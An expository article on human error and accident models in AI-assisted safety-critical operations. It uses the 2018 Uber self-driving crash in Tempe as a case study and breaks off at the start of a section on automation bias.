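# Human error and its management in AI-assisted safety-critical operations

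## What human error means when people work with AI

Human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or from what the task required. It matters most in safety-critical work such as flying, medicine, nuclear power and military operations, where a wrong dose or a wrong switch can kill. Psychologists and engineers have studied it closely since the Second World War, first in people's use of manual controls and later in their use of conventional automation, which follows fixed rules its designers wrote. People in these jobs now also work with artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data how to read a scan, propose a dose or fly an approach. In an AI-assisted operation, the AI advises, alerts or acts while a person keeps some responsibility for the result.

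People, machines, procedures, organisations and rules together produce that result, and researchers call the whole a socio-technical system. People have long argued about how much of an error belongs to the person and how much to the wider system, and an organisation's answer determines what it does after something goes wrong. The main concepts predate AI in cockpits and clinics, so AI examples of them are illustrations rather than recorded cases.

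### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason classified errors by intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he asks whether the person meant to act, whether the action went as planned, and whether the plan achieved its purpose. An error is a slip or a lapse if the action departed from the plan, and a mistake if the action followed an inadequate plan.

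A slip is a failure in carrying out an action. Reason's medical example is a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A physician using an AI tool might mean to reject the dose on the screen but press "accept" because a software update has swapped the two buttons. A lapse is a failure of memory. A pilot might intend to check an AI-proposed diversion against the remaining fuel, but answer a radio call first and forget the check. Reason notes that after an interruption, people often return to a task believing they are further along than they are.

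Mistakes come in two forms. In a rule-based mistake, the person misapplies a good rule or applies a bad one. For example, a radiologist who has learned that scans the AI marks as clear can wait until the afternoon might apply that rule to a child's scan, although the developers trained the tool on adults' scans. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person has no rule to apply and reasons from an incomplete understanding. For example, a pilot whose AI system starts an unexpected turn might conclude that it is avoiding weather, when its speech recognition has garbled a controller's instruction.

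A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually with no wish to harm anyone. For example, a clinician might sign AI-drafted notes without reading them, against hospital policy, because the schedule allows only a few minutes per patient. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour*, a chapter of Reason's book, traces routine violations to clumsy procedures and to surroundings where people are rarely punished for violations or rewarded for compliance. Reason compares these violations to the muddy short cuts that walkers wear across park lawns.

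Classifying errors matters because different types need different remedies, as Reason (1995) argued in *Understanding adverse events*. The radiologist with the wrong rule would still apply it if the buttons were redesigned, and a lecture on training data would not help the physician whose finger went to the wrong place. Records often don't show which type of error occurred. A software log may show the same click on "accept" for a slip, a mistake and a violation. The log can also be wrong. *Unreliable numbers*, an article on errors caused by bad design, warns that when a device mishandles a user's correction, its log shows the mishandled version as the user's own instruction. Some errors also fit several categories, as *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* found when it applied Reason's categories to hospital prescriptions.

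### Skill, rule and knowledge

Reason took the split between rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, who described three levels of behaviour in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983).

Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention once the person has formed an intention. A pilot holding the wings level or a nurse drawing up a syringe could not say exactly how they do it. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar situation brings to mind a stored rule. The person may have learned the rule from experience, a colleague or a written procedure, and can usually state it. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person has to set an explicit goal, form a mental model of how the system works, and test possible plans against that model or by trial and error. The three levels operate together, and the boundary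 between skill-based and rule-based behaviour shifts with training and attention.

Moving up to the knowledge-based level is hard. Rasmussen's evidence is the testimony that operators gave to Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had conventional automation and no AI. One operator explained that he had read a gauge the way he had learned from the emergency procedure, and that the procedure covered only the accidents its designers had anticipated. Another described the crew going through several procedures in search of the right one, which nobody had written.

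Rasmussen also pointed out that highly automated plants run their planned functions without human intervention but depend on their staff to handle the unforeseen. Such automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the problems for which they have no rule. AI may take over some of those problems too. CNN's Pete Muntean, in *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (May 2026), cites the Stanford researcher Mykel Kochenderfer, who said that designers of newer AI-assisted systems want them to handle a broader range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation can. If the designers succeed, pilots should be left with rarer and stranger situations, though this is an inference and no one has measured it.

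### The careless individual and the system around the act

An error type describes an act but doesn't explain why that person did it on that day. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) addresses this by separating two human contributions to accidents. An active failure is an unsafe act with immediate effect by someone in direct contact with the operation. A latent condition (a "latent failure" in the 1990 paper) is a weakness in design, staffing, data or rules that goes unnoticed until other events expose it.

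The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open because of active failures on board. The latent conditions included an overworked, short-handed crew and pressure from management to meet a tight schedule for docking at Dover. In an AI-assisted hospital, the active failure might be a doctor's decision to follow a wrong sepsis warning. The latent conditions might include training data from a different patient population and a night rota with one doctor for three wards. Reason holds that each cause is necessary and none is sufficient. He later illustrated this with the Swiss cheese model, in which layers of defence have holes that occasionally line up. He also holds that organisations can find latent conditions in advance but usually cannot foresee the exact form of the next unsafe act.

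Two attitudes to error follow from this, which *Human error* (Reason, 2000) calls the person approach and the system approach. People who take the person approach look for someone forgetful, careless or reckless, and respond with posters, discipline, retraining and more procedures. Those who take the system approach expect errors even in the best organisations, and ask how the defences failed and why the act made sense at the time. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of sixty years of research, explains this principle as local rationality, meaning that a decision has to be judged by the knowledge, goals and constraints the person had when making it.

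The best evidence for the system approach is that errors recur in the same places with different people. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied the B-17 bomber, which crashed on landing unusually often. Its switches for flaps and landing gear were identical and sat side by side, and busy pilots were retracting the gear by mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other. Read and colleagues report that such errors virtually disappeared after this and similar work on cockpit controls. Reason writes that on British railways a few signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases in which drivers passed a red light, which suggests that the problem lay more in where the signals were placed than in the drivers. *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, concludes that blaming an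 individual leaves the contributing factors in place, so the same error is likely to recur.

Reason accepts that some acts are egregious, and he wants organisations to agree in advance on the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. Explaining failures by the system can also become a reflex, just as blaming individuals can. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors*, a study of official inquiries, found that most of them favoured organisational explanations even when they were investigating one person's wrongdoing. In one case, counsel for the patients objected that the problems were mainly "personality failures".

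Hindsight makes the person approach look better than it is. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Suppose a clinician accepts 200 sound recommendations from an AI tool and then accepts the 201st, which is wrong. An investigator who starts with that case sees the warning signs at once, because the investigator already knows which of the forty values on the screen mattered. Read and colleagues describe how reviewers come to see a straight line of events and believe they would never have been so careless. Outcome bias also leads people to blame more readily when the harm is more severe, even if the act was the same. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, treated knowledge of the outcome as a factor in whether observers call something an error at all. Investigators can guard against both biases by reconstructing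 what the person could see, what else needed attention and how often the tool had been right before.

### Where the 70 to 80% figure comes from

Matthew George, chief executive of Merlin Labs, a start-up developing an AI pilot, told Muntean in 2026 that "eighty percent of accidents in aviation are still caused by human error." He said reducing that share would be a useful way to spend the company's time. The research literature makes a weaker claim. Wiegmann and Shappell's *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis* gives estimates that 70 to 80% of accidents are attributable "at least in part" to human error. NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* describes human error as "implicated" in up to 80%. The difference is large because one crash can be counted under crew error, poor maintenance and bad weather at once. The shares for different causes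 can therefore add up to far more than 100%, and a figure of 80% for human error does not mean that other causes contributed to only 20% of accidents.

To produce such a figure, investigators name the causes of each accident, and analysts sort those causes into categories and count them. The total therefore depends on where each investigation stopped. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, observed that finding causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic stop-rule, and *Unreliable numbers* says that investigations usually stop at the human operator. Read and colleagues give several reasons for this. Crews work under written rules, so a departure is easy to identify, while a designer's or a manager's choice looks like a reasonable trade-off. Decisions from years earlier may have left no documents. Courts and managers also prefer simple explanations, which cost less.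 For the same B-17 wreck, an investigator who stops in the cockpit records pilot error, and one who goes a step further records a design fault.

In data that Reason reported in 1990, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, traced 180 significant events at conventionally automated plants to 387 root causes. It classed 52% as human performance problems, 33% as design deficiencies and 7% as manufacturing deficiencies. Because people also design and manufacture the plants, Reason counted at least 92% of the causes as man-made. Operators had initiated only about 8%. The human share is thus 92%, 52% or 8%, depending on whose acts count, and a percentage means little unless the counting rule is given with it. These figures cover nuclear events and do not correct the aviation figure.

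Even a perfect count of accidents involving crew error would not show that removing pilots prevents four accidents in five, because accident files omit the flights that crews saved. In an invented example, a million flights include 10 accidents, 8 of them involving crew error, and 100 other flights on which the crew prevents a crash. Even if removing the crews prevented all 8 of those accidents, the machine replacing them would have to save 92 of the 100 other flights to keep the total at 10, and more if it caused accidents itself.

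Nobody yet has the true numbers for that sum. Holbrook (2019) said in a NASA talk, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, that the industry collects large amounts of data on failures. According to the NASA paper on human performance, it has no data on the behaviour that produces routine success. A NASA team made a similar case for pilots' everyday contribution in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024). ALPA, the pilots' union, has an interest in one answer and Merlin in the opposite one, but the gap in the data is real. Removing the pilot would also leave in place the designers, maintainers and managers who create latent conditions, and would add the people who train and update the AI.

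George's proposal is narrower than readers might infer from the 80% figure. He told CNN that Merlin wants to put AI alongside human pilots and is not about to remove them. Researchers would need to compare crews with and without the system to find out whether it reduces errors, because the 80% figure doesn't measure its effect.

### Deciding, supervising and taking over

The errors people are likely to make when working with AI depend on which part of the work they still do. When an AI recommends and a clinician chooses, the typical errors are following wrong advice (a commission error) and missing a problem because the AI did not flag it (an omission error). Both can stem from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Clinicians can also trust a tool too little. Reason warns that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning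 systems, and a clinician who has stopped trusting a tool will reject good advice along with bad.

A supervisor lets the AI act and watches it. On Merlin's demonstration flight, the software took instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered by radio, and the aircraft turned to its new course after the test pilot said "Authorize". The danger in this role is failing to detect a fault. According to Reason, this is likely when the inspector is tired, hurried or preoccupied, or does not expect a problem in that place. Expectation can even change what people see, as when train drivers see a red signal as green because it has always been green when they reached it. Approval may also drop to the skill-based level, so that the pilot says "authorize" before considering the turn. Reason wrote in 1990, about conventional automation, that operators were increasingly remote from the processes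 they nominally controlled and that elaborate defences made those processes opaque to them.

Taking over means resuming control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The person may have to work at the knowledge-based level, in a hurry, with a picture of the situation that is minutes out of date. People in this position can be expected to act as the Three Mile Island crew did when they searched for a procedure that did not exist. Slips are also more likely if the person has not recently practised the manual task.

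One pilot may take on all three roles during a single approach. A regulation that only requires a human to be present therefore does not determine which errors that person is likely to make.

### Whether to keep the term

Specialists in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, disagree about whether to keep using the term "human error". Read and colleagues find three camps. Some researchers keep the term because they think people must talk about errors to learn from them. Others reject the simple idea behind it and use it only with outsiders, for convenience. A growing group has abandoned it.

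One reason to keep the term "human error" is that everyone understands it. Calling an act an error also marks it as unintended, which can protect people from punishment meant for deliberate violations. Error categories have helped investigators learn from near misses and designers build equipment that tolerates a wrong action. The National Academies' *To Err Is Human* states that attributing an accident to human error is not the same as assigning blame, and Wilson (2016), writing for airline safety professionals, links pilots' errors to normal physical and mental limits.

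Opponents reply that the term is used with different meanings. "Nurse error" can refer to the reason a patient died, to a departure from procedure, or to the death itself. They also object that inquiries stop once error is named as the cause. Read and colleagues argue, for example, that *To Err Is Human* called for systemic change but directed attention to individual staff by conflating medical harm with medical error. Rasmussen, in an article on whether the concept helps in designing safe systems, complained that large programmes to sort behaviour into error categories had achieved no significant success. Read and colleagues recommend neutral words such as "decision", "action" and "event", but accept that "error" has a use in psychology for behaviour that departs from a person's own intention.

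Both sides agree that an investigation should not stop at error, so they disagree mostly about whether audiences can hear the word without assuming blame. Opponents of the term have some evidence, since Read and colleagues cite research in which blame-centred media coverage made people more willing to see individuals punished and less willing to hold the organisation responsible. That is a good reason to avoid the term in press statements and in the headline finding of an accident report. Dropping it from the analysis itself would do more harm, because investigators need to distinguish slips from mistakes to decide whether to change the buttons or the training. The term is worth keeping there to describe an act, provided the investigator still has to explain the act.

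## Accident models and the remedies they imply

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Investigators rely on one, often without naming it, to decide which facts to collect and where to stop, and managers then spend money to fix the problems investigators found. Competing models imply different remedies. The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is a good case for comparing them because an AI system was driving the car that struck her, a person was supervising it from the driver's seat, and US investigators published nearly second-by-second data.

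### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an automated driving system still in development. One operator, often called a safety driver, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

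The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then classified her as a bicycle for a while. Whenever the classification changed, the software dropped its record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

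The system then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber's engineers had added because they worried about false alarms. The operator got no warning when the pause began. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and started to slow the car gently, because its designers had ruled out maximum braking when it could only make a collision less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's system was driving.

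The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car (cited in Macrae, 2022, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*).

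The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of watchfulness that comes with supervising a machine. The NTSB traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also named Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's thin oversight of testing. Although the probable cause was the operator's failure, all six recommendations were addressed to organisations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

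### Three diagnoses, three repairs

If Uber's managers had blamed only the operator and dismissed her, a replacement working alone on the same eight-hour shift would probably have become distracted too. The NTSB called long spells of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and it ruled out inexperience, fatigue and intoxication in the operator. The managers would still have had a case for blaming her, because the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They might also have tightened the phone rules. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, suggests, among other measures, requiring drivers to put their phones in the glovebox before setting off. That removes one distraction, but the replacement would probably have looked away at something else.

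Managers who blamed the perception software would rewrite it, and Uber did. The new version keeps an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object, and it brakes as hard as its limit allows even when that can only lessen the impact. The braking limit mattered in this crash. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping from that speed takes about 27 metres at the software's maximum braking, and about 21 metres at the rate police thought the car and road could deliver, ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. But the engineers already knew all about this crash when they made that estimate, so it is weak evidence of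 how the system would handle the other unclassifiable objects it will encounter during development.

Managers who looked at safety management would ask why one distracted person was enough to cause a death. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the video. The unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and started to build a safety management system. These changes protect against both distracted operators and objects that are hard to classify, including objects nobody has anticipated. They also cost money every day the cars run, which is presumably partly why Uber had gone without them.

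### Layers with holes: Swiss cheese and HFACS

In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when the holes in every layer of defence line up. Active failures open holes briefly, and latent conditions can leave them open for years. In the Tempe crash, the layers were the driving software, the Volvo's emergency braking, the operators, the supervisors who could have watched video of the operators, and the state's power to refuse a test. Uber had disabled the emergency braking and cut the operators from two per car to one. A manager who works from this model adds layers, and closes long-standing holes before brief ones because they remain after any particular operator has left.

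The Swiss cheese model can mislead because its slices look separate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) objects that the model assumes failures are random. That is a little unfair to Reason, who traced latent conditions to decisions by designers and managers, but his diagram doesn't show the links between slices. Those links were strong at Uber, where engineers let the software hold back its brakes because they expected the operator to step in, while the operator was doing a job in which attention tends to fade. When two layers depend on each other like this, counting them overstates the protection.

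Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned Reason's model into a classification scheme for aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Analysts sort their findings into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In the Uber case, streaming a show would count as a violation, complacency as an adverse mental state, the failure to review video footage as inadequate supervision, and the missing safety plan as a fault of organisational process. Because analysts use the same categories, an airline or a road authority can combine findings from hundreds of accidents, see which category has the most, and fund a programme to address it.

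The categories also restrict what analysts find. Stanton and colleagues note that the four levels leave out governments and regulators, though some later versions include them. The original scheme would therefore have no category for Arizona's role. AI also fits awkwardly. The software was steering the car, but the nearest category for its faults is the "technical environment" of the person behind the wheel.

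### Drift towards the boundary

In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, who described the three levels of behaviour, proposed a wider model in which safety depends on a chain of control from government through regulators, company, managers and staff to the work itself. Laws, budgets and instructions pass down the chain, and reports of what is really happening should pass back up. Accidents become more likely when communication between the levels fails.

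His other idea was that everyday practice drifts towards the boundary of safe operation, because managers want lower costs and workers want a bearable workload. Nobody can see where the boundary is. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, adds that people may cross it repeatedly without harm, and each time they learn to think the unsafe act is safe.

Press reports that Macrae collected suggest drift at Uber. The company's leaders reportedly paid close attention to how many miles its cars drove autonomously, and the reports connect this focus with the move to a single operator. A new target in November 2017 allowed passengers one "bad experience" per ride. A few days later, engineers reportedly removed emergency braking to reduce sudden jolts. Each change made testing cheaper or the ride smoother. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this circuit about 50,000 times, which could easily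 be mistaken for proof of a safety margin.

A manager who follows Rasmussen tries to reduce the pressures people work under. At Uber, this would have meant dropping the mileage target and regularly giving senior staff figures on how often operators had to intervene. Tightening the phone rules would be a much lower priority, because operators under the same pressures would find other ways to cope.

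The model is hard to apply. Rasmussen's charting method, AcciMap, shows causes at each level with arrows between them, but Stanton and colleagues point out that it is static and does not show the drift itself. It also has no fixed categories, so two analysts can draw different charts of the same accident. The model's boundary is hard to use as a guide because it becomes visible only after someone has crossed it.

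### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Drawing on the Three Mile Island accident, Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that catastrophic accidents are "normal" in some systems, meaning that nobody can avoid them altogether. These systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways people cannot easily predict, and tight coupling means that each part depends so closely on the next that a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

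The Uber software had some of the interactive complexity and some of the tight coupling that Perrow describes. The changing classifications wiped out Herzberg's track, so the software could not predict that she was crossing and took no early action. By the time it recognised the emergency, the one-second pause used up most of the time left. All of this took less than six seconds. Engineers who accept Perrow's diagnosis are wary of adding safety devices, since each one brings new interactions, and prefer to simplify the system or loosen its connections. Macrae suggests "circuit breakers" that stop a failure from spreading, and gatekeepers who must approve every change. At Uber, new software did not have to pass a defined set of track tests before it went onto public roads.

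Perrow's theory offers little help in deciding how much complexity is too much, and it can make an accident look more mysterious than it was. Uber's operators, for example, regularly saw people crossing outside crosswalks, and their trainers taught them to watch for this. Kroll and colleagues make the same complaint about how people remember the Challenger space shuttle and other famous disasters. People knew about the hazards, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting.

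Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied how some organisations run dangerous technology with so few accidents. Their cases were nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid, all with conventional technology. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists five habits that this research found in high-reliability organisations. Their members treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough, seek several explanations for any odd event, keep a small group constantly aware of the state of operations, practise improvising, and let anyone halt the work. At Uber, by contrast, staff reportedly had no authority to ground the self-driving cars, and near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement, reportedly waited several days for review.

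Dietterich draws a stricter rule for AI from this research, that organisations should not use it where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. In 15 trials of face recognition, South Wales Police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alerts were wrong. Officers with time to check each alert might cope with that error rate, but an officer with the same software in a body camera could not when facing someone believed to be armed.

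Leveson thinks this school confuses reliability with safety. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but it is less safe in the mall. She says organisations devoted to the five habits have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, citing the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but she does not count the devoted organisations that avoided disaster. The original studies have the reverse problem, because researchers who look mainly at organisations with good records cannot tell which habits produced those records. In Tempe, though, the rival schools would have agreed on the value of a gatekeeper with the power to refuse a software release. Such a gatekeeper loosens the coupling that worried Perrow and can also halt the work.

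### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bases her accident model on the fact that accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety depends on keeping a system within set constraints, and an accident means that the controls failed to enforce them. A controller can be software, a driver, a manager or a government agency.

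*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Nancy Leveson's work to AI and lists what every controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a means of acting, feedback about the state of the system, and a model of the process it controls. When that model stops matching reality, the controller may take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

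One constraint was that the car must not close on a person in the road. The software could act only within the braking limits its designers had set, and its model of Herzberg's movement was wrong until the last 1.2 seconds. The operator could brake at any time, but she was not watching the road and the system did not alert her until it was too late. Her managers had video feedback but seldom looked at it. Arizona had no process for approving tests on safety grounds, so it never had to judge whether Uber's plan was good enough.

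This kind of analysis tends to produce specific remedies. The system could alert the operator as soon as it starts to hold back the brakes. It could slow the car whenever it keeps changing its classification of something in the road. A named manager could have the job of watching the video. Engineers can also apply this reasoning before an accident by using STPA, a hazard analysis method derived from STAMP.

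Stanton and colleagues point out that drawing the control structure takes time and expertise, that complicated human and organisational factors are hard to place in it, and that it assumes a hierarchy that may not exist. The last objection applies in Arizona. A diagram that puts the state in control of Uber leaves out that the company chose Arizona after California revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over permits, and that Arizona's governor encouraged it to test there.

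### Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III

Most of the models described so far start from accidents, although the high-reliability researchers studied organisations that had few of them. Erik Hollnagel objected to this starting point. He called what he saw as the usual approach Safety-I, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, managers react to events, and people are mainly a hazard. In his alternative, Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right. According to Hollnagel, people constantly adjust their work to conditions, and these adjustments produce both successes and occasional failures. An investigator should therefore find out how the work normally succeeds before asking why it failed. A manager should study routine work and help staff adapt, whereas a Safety-I manager would try to eliminate variation.

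Leveson rejects the claim that safety work only reacts to accidents. No industry has ever relied on that alone, she writes, and hospitals sterilise instruments before an outbreak occurs. She also rejects the proposed remedy, because she finds "going right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and poison its neighbours on the same day, so more success of one kind doesn't mean less harm of another. She also argues that people learn the wrong lesson from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation machine with conventional software, hundreds of times before a design flaw led to a massive overdose.

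She calls her own approach Safety-III. It defines safety as freedom from losses that the people affected find unacceptable, and it aims to design hazards out of the whole system, including its management and regulation. Safety-III allows for human adaptability, but holds that people can rescue a situation only if they can detect the problem in time and have some means to intervene. Uber's operator had a brake pedal, but the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to act on.

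Leveson is right that Hollnagel's terms are loose and that Uber learned little from the 50,000 circuits about the danger it was running. But she is too quick to dismiss the study of ordinary work. Uber held video of its operators on ordinary days, and anyone who watched enough of it could have learned, before someone died, how well they kept their eyes on the road. Her claim that nobody practises Safety-I is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that investigations often stop at the operator. Macrae has since moved somewhat towards Hollnagel's view. In a passage that Ansell quotes in *The AI Two-Step*, Macrae urges regulators to build "positive" capabilities for resilience as well as to reduce risks.

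### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae built his framework from the Uber crash. He analysed 48 public documents, including NTSB files, Uber's own safety reviews and investigative journalism, and grouped his findings into 24 patterns under five sources of risk. The examples in the table come from his study. The changes in the last column follow from his argument, though he does not pair them in this way.

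| Source of risk | Example at Uber | A change that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The design depended on one person's unbroken attention | Add protection that works when attention lapses |
| Organisational | No one had the dedicated job of managing operational safety | Create the role and staff it with safety specialists |
| Technological | Operators reportedly had to take over every one to three miles | Do more track and simulator work before using public roads |
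| Epistemic (what people know and fail to find out) | Testing reportedly produced more incidents than staff could review | Limit driving to what staff can analyse |
| Cultural | Some staff reportedly feared raising concerns | Let people report problems without punishment |

The epistemic row is the most original. Older models encourage organisations to learn from incidents, but Macrae argues that a company should also run an AI system only as fast as it can understand what the system is doing. An Uber manager reportedly gave much the same advice a few days before the crash, recommending that the company not drive its cars more than necessary.

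He also shows how the sources contributed to one another. The interest in mileage was cultural, the loss of the second operator was organisational, and the reliance on vigilance that made this loss so dangerous was structural. A manager who only hired a safety director would leave the mileage target in place, and the new director would spend a lot of time arguing against it.

Macrae derived the framework from the Uber crash, so it naturally fits that crash well. Many of the cultural details come from press reports, some of which rely on unnamed insiders. Macrae calls the framework provisional. His brief examples of failures in medicine and finance show that the labels can be applied elsewhere, but not that they would have helped anyone foresee those failures.

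### What machine learning strains

Most of these models were developed for machines whose designers could specify what each part should do. For a component that learns from data, the specification may be little more than a score on a test set. Kroll and colleagues argue that benchmark results, including those for fairness or safety, describe the component and cannot establish that the whole system is safe. One of their examples is a model that US health organisations used to select patients for extra care, with past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were. An analyst looking for a broken part would find none, which makes the case much harder to explain with the Swiss cheese model than with STAMP.

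STAMP can be hard to apply to a learned system because analysts must work out each controller's model of the process. Macrae describes software that advised on whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital and rated those who also had asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because the hospital always sent such patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who followed the rating would have withheld the treatment that produced the pattern. Researchers found the mistake by looking closely at hospital practice, which no diagram of the software would have shown.

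Updates can also make staff's habits unsafe. In Rasmussen's model, workers' practices drift while the machine stays much the same. When developers retrain an AI model, the machine changes as well, and staff may keep habits that suited the old version. Macrae points out that developing and operating such systems can merge into one continuous activity, so a safety review done before launch goes out of date. Large general-purpose models make it even harder to tell where one part ends and another begins. Kroll and colleagues note that treating such a model as a single component merely groups together a vast number of inputs and human choices.

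None of this requires a new science of accidents, as Kroll and colleagues also say. In the Tempe crash, the unstable classification was a machine perception problem, but engineers had set the one-second pause and the braking limit, and the other factors were staffing, oversight and law. The older models deal with all of that reasonably well. They struggle with the inside of the learned component. To examine that, an investigator needs records of the training data, the version in use and its behaviour in similar cases.

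### Whether one model works better than another

Stanton and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by applying eight methods to the Uber crash, including HFACS, AcciMap and CAST (the investigation method based on STAMP). Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level from equipment up to government. The AcciMap linked 39 decisions, actions and events, and they drew 21 possible recommendations from it. They rated AcciMap the best method overall.

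That result deserves less weight than it seems to. Two of the four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen's 1997 work, which is also the source of AcciMap, and Stanton and colleagues concede that AcciMap's good score on one of those sets is unsurprising. They scored the practical criteria themselves. For most of the methods, they found little evidence of reliability (whether different analysts reach the same answer) or validity (whether the answer is correct), which they regard as arguably the most important tests of a method.

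Their study also shows that a method that covers every level can still turn a factual mistake into a remedy. They worked from a preliminary report and news stories, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. They identified the missing standards, the lone operator and the disabled emergency braking, all of which appear in the NTSB's later account. But they also wrote that the road had no lighting and recommended more lighting. The NTSB found that street lights lit the road and that five of the six near the site were working.

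The number of causes found is a poor measure of success, because a manager given 39 of them still has to choose which to act on. To learn which model leads to better remedies, researchers would have to give the same accident files to several teams, see their recommendations carried out, and compare the harm that followed. Stanton and colleagues did not attempt this. Leveson credits system safety engineering with aviation's very low accident rates, but she uses the term to cover design, training, regulation and investigation together, so we cannot tell from the record what any one accident model contributed. She also describes a hospital, with no AI involved, where staff failed to give a patient a necessary drug before a new kind of surgery. After the third such case, a team investigated with her methods. A conventional inquiry might have stopped at the nurse's mistake, but the team found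 that nobody had told the nurse about the new duty and that the handover procedure did not mention the drug. This is a better explanation, but Leveson does not report whether the omissions stopped.

A good explanation of an accident doesn't help prevent another unless someone acts on it. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, steered by the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing the road. As Dobbe recounts, the NTSB found that the system could not recognise such a truck and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. In 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a truck, in what Macrae calls a near-identical sequence.

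## Accepting wrong advice and missing what the AI does not flag

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, when airliners already used conventional automation, not AI, to monitor engines and give crews instructions. In an early simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false alert calling for an engine shutdown shut the engine down. Yet in interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce an engine's power to idle after such an alert. Asking crews how they would handle a false alert would therefore have misled an airline.

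Shutting down a healthy engine on bad advice is a commission error. Simulator studies of conventional automation also found omission errors. In a 2001 study, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automatic alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. In a 2005 study, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when working without the device. Researchers have since tested for both types of error with AI, or with advice that participants believed came from AI.

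### Following wrong advice

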